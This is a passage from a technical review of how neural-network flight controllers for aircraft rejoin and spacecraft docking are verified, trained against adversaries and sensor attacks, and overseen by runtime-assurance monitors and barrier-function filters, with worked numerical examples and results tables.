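If the verifier found a state that broke a condition, Mandal and colleagues added nearby states to the training data, retrained both the controller and $V$, and checked again. With a single $V$, they could cover starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis. A chain of five such functions, each guiding the spacecraft into the region covered by the next, extended this to 11 metres and took just under six hours. This proves both safety and arrival, but only for a small controller, with 20 neurons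 per layer, and for starting positions much closer than the 70 to 106 metres of the ARCH benchmark.

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a docking spacecraft always gets closer or slows down within a few steps. They could not prove this for the original 256-neuron network, which often drifted away for many steps before turning back. Such a detour isn't necessarily unsafe, but it breaks the rule they were trying to prove. After they shrank the network and changed the reward to favour direct paths, the rule held in all 71 regions they checked. They could not verify the docking task with forward reachability, because they found no sequence of sets that ended inside the goal. An engineer who wants a proof may therefore have to plan for it before training, since a controller that flies well may still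 be too hard to analyse.

The published proofs for the rejoin are narrower. Krish and colleagues certified noise thresholds for individual starting states, and others have analysed the network's individual decisions. Nobody seems to have proved a learned rejoin controller safe from a whole region of starting states. Such a proof should be harder than one for docking, because the docking target is passive, while a wingman's lead can turn and change speed.

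### Every proof is about a model

Small differences between models can matter. For one of the ten ACAS Xu encounters, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in each tool from matching starting conditions. Both tools were meant to model the same aircraft and networks, yet the aircraft's sideways positions differed by 243 feet on average, apparently because tiny numerical differences led to different commands at one step. The encounter was safe in both tools with plenty of room, but in a rejoin, 243 feet would use up more than two thirds of the wingman's 350-foot margin.

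Computer-checked proofs have this limit too. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) proves that the spacecraft docks within a computed number of steps and stays docked, and the proofs are checked in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. But they use a model that allows unlimited thrust, while Mandal and colleagues' model limits each thrust component to one newton.

Rounding on the flight computer can make the network's output differ slightly from the one in the proof. Teuber (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, proves a controller safe for unlimited time under any perturbation up to a fixed size, then chooses a number format whose rounding errors stay within that limit.

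Assumptions about how people and other aircraft behave can decide the result. In the vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, one starting climb rate is safe if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, and unsafe if the pilot always chooses the worst. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, simulated a million random encounters at equal altitude for each of several behaviours of the other aircraft. About 8 ended in a collision when the other aircraft flew straight, compared with 411 to 599 when it held a constant turn. A proof that assumes the lead flies straight would leave out the manoeuvres most dangerous to a wingman.

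An engineer can include more of these possibilities by letting the lead, the sensors and the wind vary within limits, at the price of larger sets and harder proofs. Some chance remains that reality will exceed the limits:

$$P(\text{collision})\ \le\ P(\text{collision within the limits})+P(\text{limits exceeded})$$

A proof rules out collisions only on flights that stay within the limits it assumes. If the lead turns harder than that on one flight in 10,000, the proof alone can't support a collision rate below one in 10,000. Engineers have to estimate from real flights how often flights exceed the limits, and the rule of three applies to that estimate too. The X-62A made 21 flights in the dogfighting programme. If that many flights all stayed within the limits, up to 13% of flights could still exceed them, at 95% confidence.

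## Training the controller against an adversary

The colliding flights that a search finds can also be used to train the controller. The adversaries described so far attacked a network whose weights were fixed. In *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, the controller and the adversary train against each other. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for simulated robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted controllers that would still work outside the simulator, so they treated any mismatch with reality, such as a wrong friction value, as an extra force on the robot. They then trained an adversary to apply the most harmful forces it could find.

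### A game between two networks

At every step, both networks observe the state and act, and the simulator advances according to both actions. The controller's reward is $r_t$ and the adversary's is $-r_t$. With $\theta$ for the controller's weights and $\nu$ for the adversary's, training looks for

$$\max_\theta\ \min_\nu\ J(\theta,\nu),\qquad J(\theta,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

The inner minimum is a given controller's average return against its worst adversary. The outer maximum selects the controller with the highest worst-case average. The result depends on how strong the adversary is allowed to be, because the method is ordinary reinforcement learning when the adversary has zero strength, and an adversary with unlimited strength can defeat any controller.

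Nobody can compute the inner minimum exactly for neural networks, so Pinto and colleagues approximate it by alternating:

1. Hold the adversary's weights fixed and train the controller for some rounds.
2. Hold the controller's weights fixed and train the adversary for some rounds.
3. Repeat until neither improves.

Training against a fixed adversary works poorly because the controller can simply adapt to that adversary's behavior. In a hypothetical rejoin, the adversary controls the lead, which turns left or right. The wingman can approach from either side, and a turn towards it causes a collision. Against a lead that always turns left, the wingman learns to approach from the right. When the adversary is trained next, it learns to turn right. The wingman then changes sides, the adversary changes back, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. Training makes progress only if the wingman finds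 an approach that works against both turns, such as coming in more slowly from farther back.

### Counterexamples as training data

An adversary with the reward $-r_t$ is trained to lower the controller's return, which it can do without causing collisions. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Nair and Althoff, 2020) replaces the adversary network with a falsifier that minimises the specification margin, so nobody has to design a reward for the falsifier.

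They tested this on two simulated car controllers, a braking assistant and an adaptive cruise control. The specification, written in a logic closely related to STL, required that the car never hit the car in front or drive backwards. Each controller first trained normally for 200,000 steps, because learning was slower when the adversary interfered too early. Then, every ten rounds of training, a cross-entropy search found ten combinations of starting conditions and accelerations for the car in front that made the current controller fail, and training continued on those.

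The comparison covered ten controllers per method. The table shows the share of test drives that ended in a collision, over 28,037 drives based on recorded German motorway traffic and another 28,037 with random accelerations.

| Training | Braking, recorded traffic | Braking, random | Cruise control, recorded traffic | Cruise control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 6.05% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
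| Adversary network | 2.70% | 3.59% | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| Falsifier | 0.015% | 0.025% | 0 | 0 |

The difference can't be fully explained by Wang, Nair and Althoff's suggestion that an adversary network seeks low reward, not necessarily danger. The braking assistant's reward was −1 for a collision or for reversing and 0 otherwise, so its adversary gained only from violations, and the falsifier still did about 150 times better. A more likely reason is that the margin distinguishes near misses from safer runs and this reward does not. The falsifier also chose the starting distance between the cars, which was random for the adversary network. For controllers with no observed collisions, the rule of three puts each one's collision rate below about one in 9,000.

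Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, applied the idea to more complicated rules. They simulated a ship that moves much like a Dubins aircraft. Once an encounter has lasted a minute, the rules require a ship that has to give way to turn by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds and be off the collision course within 150.

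A conditional rule's margin provides little information until the condition is met, so the falsifier first steered the other ship into an encounter and then looked for a violation. The other ship also had to obey the rules. In each training round, the falsifier prepared 16 scenarios, using up to 320 simulations for each. The table compares ordinary training with three versions of falsification training, each using a different search method, on 10,000 random scenarios.

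| Outcome | Ordinary training | Falsification training |
|---|---|---|
| Ship reached its goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| A give-way rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Ship obeyed the rule when it applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Ship obeyed the rule or none applied | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |

The third row improves clearly, but the last row hardly changes. Ships trained on counterexamples handled encounters better but also got into more of them, so the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%. The benefit was much larger on scenarios that the falsifiers had produced, where compliance when a rule applied was 36% after ordinary training and 72–73% after falsification training.

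After training against the adversary, the ships reached their goals far less often on random scenarios. Müller and colleagues describe a trade-off between obeying the rules and reaching the goal, and their example runs show larger evasive turns. Some of the ships may only have needed more time, since each run covered 20 minutes. A wingman trained this way might keep its distance from the lead but often fail to join up.

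### A fixed-wing aircraft with the wrong aerodynamics

The closest evidence from aircraft is in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2025). They trained a network to fly a simulated model aeroplane with a 2.1-metre wingspan along figure-eight paths. The simulator was far more realistic than the Dubins model because it computed forces and rotation in all directions and added sensor noise, delayed commands, gusts and a steady wind of 3 to 7 metres per second.

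At each step, the adversary could shift six aerodynamic coefficients that determine the forces and turning moments on the aircraft, within limits on size and rate of change taken from flight data. For comparison, other networks trained with random shifts under the same limits. Each combination of training type and length produced four networks, and each network flew 1,000 test trials. The adversary used in the tests had trained against a conventional controller, so none of the networks had trained against it.

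The table shows averages over the four networks in each group. "Maximum error" is the largest distance from the path in a trial, averaged over all trials. "Control effort" is the total size of the network's corrections to the planned commands.

| Model error in training | Rounds | Mean error (m) | Maximum error (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.67 |
| Random | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 | 5.16 |
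| Adversarial | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 | 5.56 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 | 5.01 |

After 500 rounds, adversarial training had the best average on all three measures. The advantage is clearest for the maximum error, where the worst of the four adversarially trained networks (6.76 metres) beat the best randomly trained one (6.92 metres). For the mean error, the groups overlap slightly. Adversarial training uses twice as much simulation per round, since the adversary needs its own flights, but the extra simulation probably doesn't explain the result, because random training gained no accuracy between 100 and 500 rounds.

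After 100 rounds, the adversarially trained networks had the largest errors, and an engineer who stopped there would have concluded that the method does harm. Marquis and colleagues think the networks had not converged, because they had to learn to fly while the adversary was also learning.

A second experiment compared one new network, trained adversarially for 1,000 rounds, with a conventional controller derived from a mathematical model of the aircraft. Each flew 1,000 trials per condition.

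| Controller | Model error in test | Mean error (m) | Maximum error (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Random | 2.29 | 6.50 | 5.05 |
| Network | Adversarial | 2.77 | 8.02 | 5.89 |
| Conventional | Random | 4.98 | 9.90 | 5.37 |
| Conventional | Adversarial | 5.96 | 12.12 | 6.32 |

The network did better throughout. But the comparison didn't include a randomly trained network, so we can't tell how much of the lead came from the adversary and how much from using a neural network at all. Marquis and colleagues also caution that other formulations and tuning could change the results. They have not yet flown the controller on a real aircraft.

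All these figures measure tracking error, not violations of a safety specification. In the first experiment, the best group rarely strayed more than 15 metres from the path, while the others occasionally reached 25. Even the best group would fail a requirement to always stay within 15 metres, and the study does not count such failures.

For each of the three position coordinates, the controller's reward at every step includes the term $0.5\,e^{-0.37|y|}$, where $y$ is the error in metres. Increasing the error from 0 to 3 metres lowers the reward by about 0.34 per step, while increasing it from 10 to 20 metres lowers it by about 0.01. The adversary therefore gains most by causing small errors all the time, rather than the large errors that would be dangerous beside another aircraft.

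### Corrupted sensors and overwritten commands

Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, defend against false sensor readings without training an adversary. They train a controller for a simulated quadcopter in two stages. In the first, a "teacher" network receives the drone's state and information available only in simulation, such as which sensor is under attack and how strongly. It condenses these inputs into 20 numbers, which the controller learns to use to fly the drone. In the second stage, a "student" network learns to produce the same 20 numbers from the last 200 time steps of sensor data. In flight, the drone uses only the student and the controller. The sensor history matters because a false position that looks normal on its own may not fit the drone's recent movement.

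The attacks targeted five sensors, including GPS drift of 1 to 20 metres and gyroscope errors of 1 to 90 degrees. An ordinary network without the student crashed every time under the GPS and gyroscope attacks. A hybrid that uses a learned controller in unsafe zones and a conventional one elsewhere completed 42% of missions and crashed in 41%, on average across the five sensors. The table compares ARMOR with adversarial training, listing completed missions first and crashes second.

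| Attack in the test | Adversarial training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the five sensors | 83%, 0% | 87%, 0% |
| GPS error that grows slowly | 63%, 18% | 81%, 0% |
| Gyroscope, after training on GPS attacks only | 0%, 60% | 60%, 0% |
| Gyroscope and accelerometer, after GPS only | 0%, 75% | 50%, 10% |
| GPS, after training on gyroscope attacks only | 5%, 70% | 70%, 5% |
| GPS and accelerometer, after gyroscope only | 5%, 80% | 55%, 8% |

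Adversarial training worked nearly as well as ARMOR against familiar attacks but failed almost completely against new ones. It also needed about twice as many training steps. It's unclear how much of ARMOR's advantage comes from the teacher and how much from memory, because the ordinary network in the comparison had neither.

Cleaning up the observations does not protect against malicious software that changes the command afterwards. *ASGARD* extends the teacher-and-student design with a third network, a monitor between the controller and the motors. The monitor receives the possibly altered command, the student's summary and a prediction of the drone's next state, and it outputs a corrected command at every step. The attacks add an error to one of the four commands or to all four. The table again lists completed missions first and crashes second.

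| Command attacked | Ordinary network | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18%, 69% | 25%, 57% | 95%, 0% |
| Roll | 19%, 80% | 23%, 75% | 94%, 0% |
| Thrust | 61%, 3% | 68%, 0% | 97%, 0% |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64%, 35% | 85%, 14% | 94%, 0% |
| All four | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% | 67%, 10% |

After training on attacks against the pitch command only, ASGARD completed an average of 77% of missions under attacks on the other three commands, compared with 49% for ARMOR. After training on gain attacks only, ASGARD averaged 74% and ARMOR 31%. Against a slowly growing roll error, ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR completed none.

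ARMOR is a weak baseline here. It also trained on altered commands, but its designers built it to cope with false sensor readings, and it cannot correct a command once the controller has issued it. *ASGARD* did not test earlier defences that train the controller against an adversary that alters its commands, which would have been fairer comparisons. The paper also assumes that the attacker can overwrite the controller's command but not the monitor's inputs or its corrected output. Under that assumption, a second copy of the controller inside the monitor could recompute the original command exactly, and a learned correction might be unnecessary. Both drone studies used a single simulated quadcopter, which, unlike a wingman, can stop and hover.

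### Objections and replies

**The controller is robust only to what it trained against.** The best evidence for this is the ARMOR table and the taxi agent of Gross and colleagues, which became immune to attacks on one input but more vulnerable to attacks on all the others. Training against more varied adversaries partly helps. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), controllers that trained against groups of three or five adversaries earned more reward in unfamiliar test conditions than controllers that trained against one. In one case, training against a single adversary gave no benefit or did slight harm. But if every adversary in a group can alter only the GPS reading, the controller still gets no practice with a faulty gyroscope, so engineers have to list the possible kinds of error themselves.

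**It flies worse when nothing is wrong.** For linear systems, this follows from the mathematics. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) studies an adversary that pays $\gamma^2$ times the square of each push. When the state is a single number, the best controller against it behaves as if the future cost of an error were

$$M=\frac{\gamma^2P}{\gamma^2-P}$$

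instead of $P$, the cost before the adversary's next push. If pushing is very expensive, $M$ is close to $P$ and the controller is the ordinary optimal one. As $\gamma^2$ falls towards $P$, $M$ grows without limit, and beyond that point the adversary can profit from arbitrarily large pushes.

Suppose a wingman is $x$ feet out of place and corrects by $u$ at each step, with a penalty of $x^2+u^2$. The ordinary optimal controller removes 62% of the error at each step, while the robust one, with $\gamma^2=4.2$, removes 75%. Under a steady push of one foot per step, the robust controller settles 1.33 feet out of place and the ordinary one 1.62. In random gusts, though, the robust controller's average penalty is 3% higher.

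This loss is certain only if the ordinary controller is already optimal, which trained networks seldom are. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each task, and on four simulated robots the adversarially trained ones scored higher on average even without any disturbance. Memory can also help. Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, point out that a controller without memory may become overcautious because it must use one behaviour for every condition, whereas a controller with memory can use recent observations to identify the current condition. They train a network on randomly varied aerodynamics, without an adversary, to correct a conventional flight controller, and add a safety filter. The ships' loss remains a concern despite these findings, because it was far more than 3%.

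**Training is unstable.** Pinto and colleagues warned of this, and the 100-round networks of Marquis and colleagues are an example. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, cite earlier work in which the method had trouble converging even on simple linear problems. In their own tests, the adversary kept knocking over a simulated walking robot, which learned little once it had fallen. Their algorithm estimates future reward with two networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating the reward. They found that attacks make the two estimates disagree more, which makes the lower one too low.

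Wu and colleagues therefore penalise disagreement between the two estimates, and they penalise the adversary for attacking when the robot is already unsteady. On the walking task, easing off at those moments gave higher and steadier returns, while attacking harder made training worse. It would be useful to know whether the same holds for a wingman 200 feet from the lead, which most needs practice when it is already unsteady.

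Adversarial training does not guarantee that a controller meets its safety specification. Even a perfect solution of the min-max problem would only maximise an average return, and alternating training finds only an approximate solution. Müller and colleagues say that guaranteed compliance requires a separate safeguard during operation. Adversarial training can produce a better controller, but engineers still have to test or verify it from scratch.

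### A fair retest

Few of these studies attacked the finished controller as hard as they could have. Marquis and colleagues tested theirs with an adversary trained to disturb a different controller. ARMOR and ASGARD were tested on preset error patterns rather than against an attacker that adapted to them. The falsified scenarios used to test the ship controllers came from training, and many targeted half-trained controllers. About one in thirty came from the tested controller's own training.

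To retest the new controller fairly, an engineer should freeze its weights and train a new adversary against it. The adversary left over from training is a poor substitute because the controller has adapted to it over millions of steps. Adversarial training varies from run to run, so the engineer should train several adversaries from different random weights and add a falsification search, which may find failures that they miss. The engineer should also test the old controller in the same way with the same number of simulations, because otherwise a drop in failures may only mean that the search against the new controller was weaker.

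The specification and the limits on disturbances must also stay the same in the retest. If the original test required 150 feet of separation while the lead turned at up to 3 degrees per second, a retest at 2 degrees per second would give better margins even if the controller had not improved. The retest must also include the requirement to rejoin, because otherwise a wingman that has learned to stay away will pass.

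An engineer could retrain the sixteen-command rejoin controller, repeat the tree search of Krish and colleagues from the same 16 starting points with the same time limit, and compare the lowest noise threshold with the original 7.2%. An increase to 12%, for example, would indicate that the new controller withstands larger sensor errors from those points, regardless of the adversary used in training.

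## Monitors that override the controller in flight

Because retraining can't guarantee safety, engineers can also use *runtime assurance* (RTA), in which a monitor between the network and the aircraft checks each command during flight and changes or replaces it when safety is threatened. The monitor only has to keep the aircraft apart, not fly a good rejoin, so it can be simple enough to analyse by hand. Engineers therefore hope that certifiers will require less of the network.

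### Switching to a backup

In the simplest design, the network flies until the monitor detects danger. A backup controller then takes over and, for example, slows the wingman down. Some monitors return control to the network as soon as the danger has passed. Others are "latched" and keep the backup in control until a set condition is met.

The difficulty is deciding when to switch. Miller and colleagues show that a monitor can switch too late if it simulates the next few seconds and switches only when the wingman would come too close to the lead. Suppose the wingman is 470 feet behind the lead, closing at 100 feet per second, and can slow by 10 feet per second each second. A two-second simulation puts it 270 feet behind, outside the 150-foot limit, so the network keeps control. But the backup would need 500 feet to stop the closure, and only 320 feet remain before the limit. A monitor that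 simulated five seconds would have switched just in time at this closing speed, but too late at any higher one.

A safe rule switches to the backup before the aircraft leaves the *recoverable set*. This set contains no unsafe states, and from any state in it, the backup keeps the aircraft inside the set. It can be smaller than the viability kernel because it includes only states from which one particular backup can keep the aircraft safe.

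The rule is cautious because it overrides the network in every state outside the recoverable set, even when the network might have recovered by itself. Miller and colleagues measured how often the untrusted controller stayed in charge under two kinds of switch, one based on reachability analysis and the other their learned switch. The table gives averages over 100 random scenarios of each type. No scenario ended in a violation with either switch.

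| Scenario | Reachability switch | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Dubins follower | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| Dubins follower with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft in three dimensions | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four followers in a V | 53.8% | 46.8% |

With the reachability switch, the Dubins follower spent over 92% of its time on the backup, so the controller under test was rarely in control. The learned switch usually did better and was much faster, taking 6 milliseconds per decision for the four followers, compared with 876 for the reachability switch. In 876 milliseconds, a wingman closing at 50 feet per second covers 44 feet. But the learned switch is itself a neural network, so an engineer who uses it also needs evidence that the switch is safe.

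### Changing the command as little as possible

A filter corrects the network's command instead of replacing the network. The usual version relies on a *control barrier function*, $h(x)$, which is positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The safe set is

$$C=\{x : h(x)\ge 0\}$$

To keep the aircraft in this set, the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

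Here $u$ is the command and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge of the set, $h$ is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, $h$ is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition holds throughout the flight, $h$ never drops below $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a flight that starts safe stays safe. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the network's:

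$$u=\arg\min_{v}\ \lVert v-u_{\text{network}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,v)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

If the network's command already meets the condition, it passes through unchanged.

When a wingman is directly behind a lead that flies straight at a steady speed, the separation $s$ and closing speed $c$ satisfy $\dot s=-c$ and $\dot c=a$, where $a$ is the wingman's acceleration.

The filter can't directly use $h=s-150$, the distance left before the limit, because its rate of change is $-c$, which doesn't contain $a$. The condition becomes $c\le\alpha(s-150)$, and the throttle can't change whether that holds at a given moment. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* states the general rule that such an $h$ can't be used directly to design a safe controller.

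The barrier therefore has to include closing speed. If the wingman can slow by $b$ feet per second each second, it needs $c^2/2b$ feet to stop closing, and this must be no more than $s-150$. Rearranging gives a barrier of the kind that Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, use to keep one spacecraft from hitting another:

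$$h=v_b-c,\qquad v_b=\sqrt{2b\,(s-150)}$$

Here $v_b$ is the highest closing speed from which full braking still works. Differentiating $h$ and putting the result into the condition gives an upper limit on the wingman's acceleration:

$$a\ \le\ \alpha\,(v_b-c)-\frac{b\,c}{v_b}$$

With $b=10$, $\alpha=0.5$ and a separation of 470 feet, $v_b$ is 80 feet per second. The limit then depends on the closing speed:

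| Closing speed (ft/s) | Highest acceleration allowed (ft/s²) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +15 | none, as the wingman can't accelerate that hard |
| 72 | −5 | the wingman must slow down |
| 80 | −10 | full braking |
| 100 | −22.5 | impossible, already outside the safe set |

All four rows have the same separation, so a rule based on distance alone would treat them alike.

Suppose the wingman is closing at 72 feet per second and the network commands it to hold speed. The filter changes the acceleration from 0 to −5 feet per second squared. After one second, the separation is about 400 feet and the closing speed is 67 feet per second, so the wingman needs 224 feet to stop closing and has 250 before it reaches the limit. Without the filter, one second of the harmless-looking command would leave it 398 feet away and still closing at 72 feet per second. It would then need 259 feet and have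 only 248, so braking could no longer keep it outside the limit.

In this example, if the wingman starts in the safe set and the lead holds its speed, the filter never commands more than full braking, because $c/v_b$ is at most 1. If the lead may brake at 5 feet per second squared, the wingman's full braking of 10 may reduce the closing speed by only 5 feet per second each second. The engineer must then recalculate $v_b$ with $b=5$, which lowers the highest safe closing speed at 470 feet from 80 to 57 feet per second.

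The filter is even harder to design when an aircraft has to roll before it can turn, as in the three-dimensional model in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing*. Acceleration and pitch commands change the velocity directly, but a roll command first changes the bank angle, so it does not appear in the barrier's derivative even when the barrier includes velocity. The paper uses backstepping, which builds the barrier in stages, to obtain a filter that accelerates, pitches and rolls the aircraft to avoid a collision.

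That filter kept a simulated aircraft away from other aircraft and inside a boundary, both in the simple model and in a more detailed one. However, its proof assumes that the aircraft can carry out commands of any size. The paper notes that simply capping the commands loses the guarantee, so it tunes the filter until the commands stay within reasonable bounds in simulation.

### Have Leash

Have Leash is a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly a rejoin on a crewed lead aircraft while a barrier filter monitors it. One aim of the project was to be the first to flight-test a filtering monitor on a full-scale aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* examines what could go wrong, so that engineers can write the safety requirements before they build the system.

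The wingman would be the X-62A or a Learjet with similar test equipment. It would stand in for an uncrewed aircraft but carry a safety pilot and a test engineer. The lead would fly planned manoeuvres in daylight and good weather, with no adversary and no other traffic nearby except perhaps a camera plane. In some tests the lead would exist only in a simulator on the ground, so the real wingman could not collide with it. The first objectives cover the filter's own performance, and later ones cover two networks, one trained without the filter and one trained with it.

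Three layers of protection would surround the network:

| Layer | What it monitors | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | distance to the lead, and the *geofence* (the boundary of the permitted airspace) | adjust the network's command |
| Envelope monitor | the wingman's own flight, such as speed, angle of attack, sideslip and structural load | hand control to the safety pilot |
| Safety pilot | separation and geofence as a backup, plus the "soft" constraints | take control at any time |

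The soft constraints are desirable rules that the filter doesn't enforce. Within 500 feet, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and the wingman should fly no higher than the lead so that the safety pilot can see it. Between 100 and 300 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second. It should also stay 50 feet away from the path the lead flew in the last minute, to avoid its jet wash. The filter has no model of jet wash and could steer the wingman into it while avoiding a collision, so the analysis leaves that danger to the pilot.

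An earlier test, Have Raider, was designed to evaluate an autonomous rejoin with a conventional controller on the aircraft that is now the X-62A. The aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened, and the safety pilot provided the protection.

### Tracing a wrong position to a requirement

The analysts work backwards from losses, starting with five *accidents*: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. They then identify six *hazards* that could lead to these accidents, such as flying too close to another aircraft or losing control. Next, they examine how each signal between parts of the system could be unsafe. A signal may be wrong for the situation, missing, too early, too late, or of the wrong duration. Each of these is an *unsafe control action*. The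 analysts describe how each one could arise and write a requirement to prevent it.

A wrong report of the lead's position shows the method at work. The accident is a death or the loss of an aircraft, and the hazard is a violation of minimum separation. The analysis meets the same error at three points in the system:

| Unsafe control action | How it could arise | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The lead sends the wingman an incorrect position | sensor error, noise or corrupted transmission | both aircraft check that the position is reasonable, and the wingman follows a contingency plan if the error is too large |
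| The filter outputs a command that breaks separation | a fault in the position report it receives | the filter checks its inputs against their history and the aircraft's limits, and warns the pilot that it has failed if they make no sense |
| The airframe passes on an incorrect state, and the network and filter act on it | an error in an onboard sensor | the safety pilot checks the instruments against the view outside |

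Checking each component for breakdowns could miss the problem in the second row, because a filter that works perfectly will still output an unsafe command if its input is wrong. The exercise also exposed gaps in the design, so the team added several feedback signals and a check that the wingman starts each test far enough from both the lead and the geofence.

The method produces requirements. It doesn't show that a design meets them or estimate how likely each failure is. Some requirements also call for contingency plans that still have to be worked out, which the analysis describes as a non-trivial task. For example, a wingman that rejects a position report might hold its course, loiter or return to base. Holding course 200 feet from a lead that has just started to turn towards the wingman could be the worst choice available.

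### When the filter gets the same wrong position

The main objection to a filter is that the same bad data can cause errors in both the filter and the network. In Have Leash, a single signal carries the lead's reported position to the network, the filter, the envelope monitor and the crew. The envelope monitor wouldn't catch an error in that signal, because its limits apply to the wingman's own flight. Only the pilot has an independent source, the view through the canopy, which an uncrewed wingman would lack.

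If the lead appears 72 feet farther ahead than it is in the tail chase, the filter would keep the reported separation above 150 feet, but the true separation could fall to 78 feet. An error of about that size caused a collision with the rejoin network of Krish and colleagues. The filter would then violate the specification, but a constant error can't bring the true separation below the 150-foot limit by more than the error itself. The network has no such bound, because a small error can change its command completely.

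Dunlap and colleagues saw a mild version of this in the laboratory. They used a quadrotor to imitate a spacecraft, with a controller that deliberately steered it towards another craft and a filter that had to keep the two 10 metres apart. When the filter received positions from the laboratory's motion-capture system instead of simulated ones, the craft crossed the limit, then hovered around it without colliding. The barrier condition should work this way, because the filter pushes $h$ back up when it becomes negative. But the only disturbance was ordinary noise, and a spoofer could make the error much larger.

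The simplest remedy is a larger margin. In the search by Krish and colleagues, the lead appeared up to about 93 feet from its true position. If the filter kept a reported separation of 243 feet instead of 150, the true separation would stay at least 150 feet despite a random or adversarial position error of that size. Closing speed needs a separate allowance. *Robust* barrier functions, which Dunlap and colleagues suggest for their own filter, build such allowances into the condition.

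Widening the margin to 243 feet would leave the wingman less room to maneuver. At 500 feet from the lead, it would have 257 feet to spare instead of 350. The wider margin would also rule out most of the range between 100 and 300 feet, for which Have Leash has a closing-speed rule. If the sensors are poor enough, the filter can guarantee separation only by preventing the rejoin.

Reasonableness checks need less room, but an attacker can send false reports that pass them. A lead aircraft flying at 300 feet per second and turning at 3 degrees per second deviates from a straight path by about 8 feet in the first second, so a check could reject a report that jumps by 50 feet. But a false position that drifts by 5 feet per second would look like a gentle manoeuvre and be 72 feet off after about 14 seconds. A stricter check would catch slower drifts but also reject more genuine reports, and each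 false alarm could end a test or send the wingman away from the formation. Under the Have Leash analysis, engineers set acceptable rates for both missed detections and false alarms.

An independent sensor is the strongest defense against false GPS signals because they don't affect a camera or an infrared pod. It adds weight and cost, and it can fail in its own ways, for example in cloud. If the two sensors disagree, the monitor can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it needs a third sensor or an action that is safe whichever one is wrong.

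These remedies work best together. If a camera can reveal any position error above 40 feet, the filter's margin only has to cover 40 feet plus however much the error could grow before the wingman responds. The margin then depends on a measured property of the camera rather than a guess about what an attacker can do.

### How a monitor changes the network behind it

Engineers can also switch the monitor on during training, so that the network learns without crashing, but the network may come to rely on it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this reliance by training 880 agents on a pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. They varied the monitor, the learning algorithm and what the agent learned from an intervention, and trained ten agents for each combination.

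In two-dimensional docking, the spacecraft had to obey the same speed limit as in the ARCH docking benchmark. The table shows results for proximal policy optimisation with a monitor that switches to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe set. The last column gives the number of violations per episode with the monitor off.

| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps in violation, monitor off |
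|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no safety penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Monitor, penalty for each intervention | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Monitor, agent learns from the corrected command | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The agents in the third row docked almost as often without the monitor as with it, but they broke the speed limit on two thirds of their steps. An engineer who looked only at the docking rate could easily miss this. During training, the monitor had slowed the agents whenever they went too fast, without penalizing them. Adding a small penalty for each intervention almost eliminated the violations.

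Agents clearly depended on another monitor, which simulates the backup's path instead of using a predefined safe set. Agents trained without a penalty docked in 92% of episodes with the monitor on and 34% with it off. With the penalty, the drop was smaller, from 73% to 46%. In three-dimensional docking, however, agents trained with the same monitor and a penalty did equally well with it on or off. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence forms only sometimes and varies with the random numbers used in training.

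Across all the experiments, penalising violations without a monitor was the most reliable way to train. A monitor is therefore mainly useful during training when crashes would be costly, which they aren't in a simulator. None of the tasks involved an aircraft, but a wingman's network that relied on its monitor would be most dangerous when the monitor failed, so engineers should test it with the monitor on and off.

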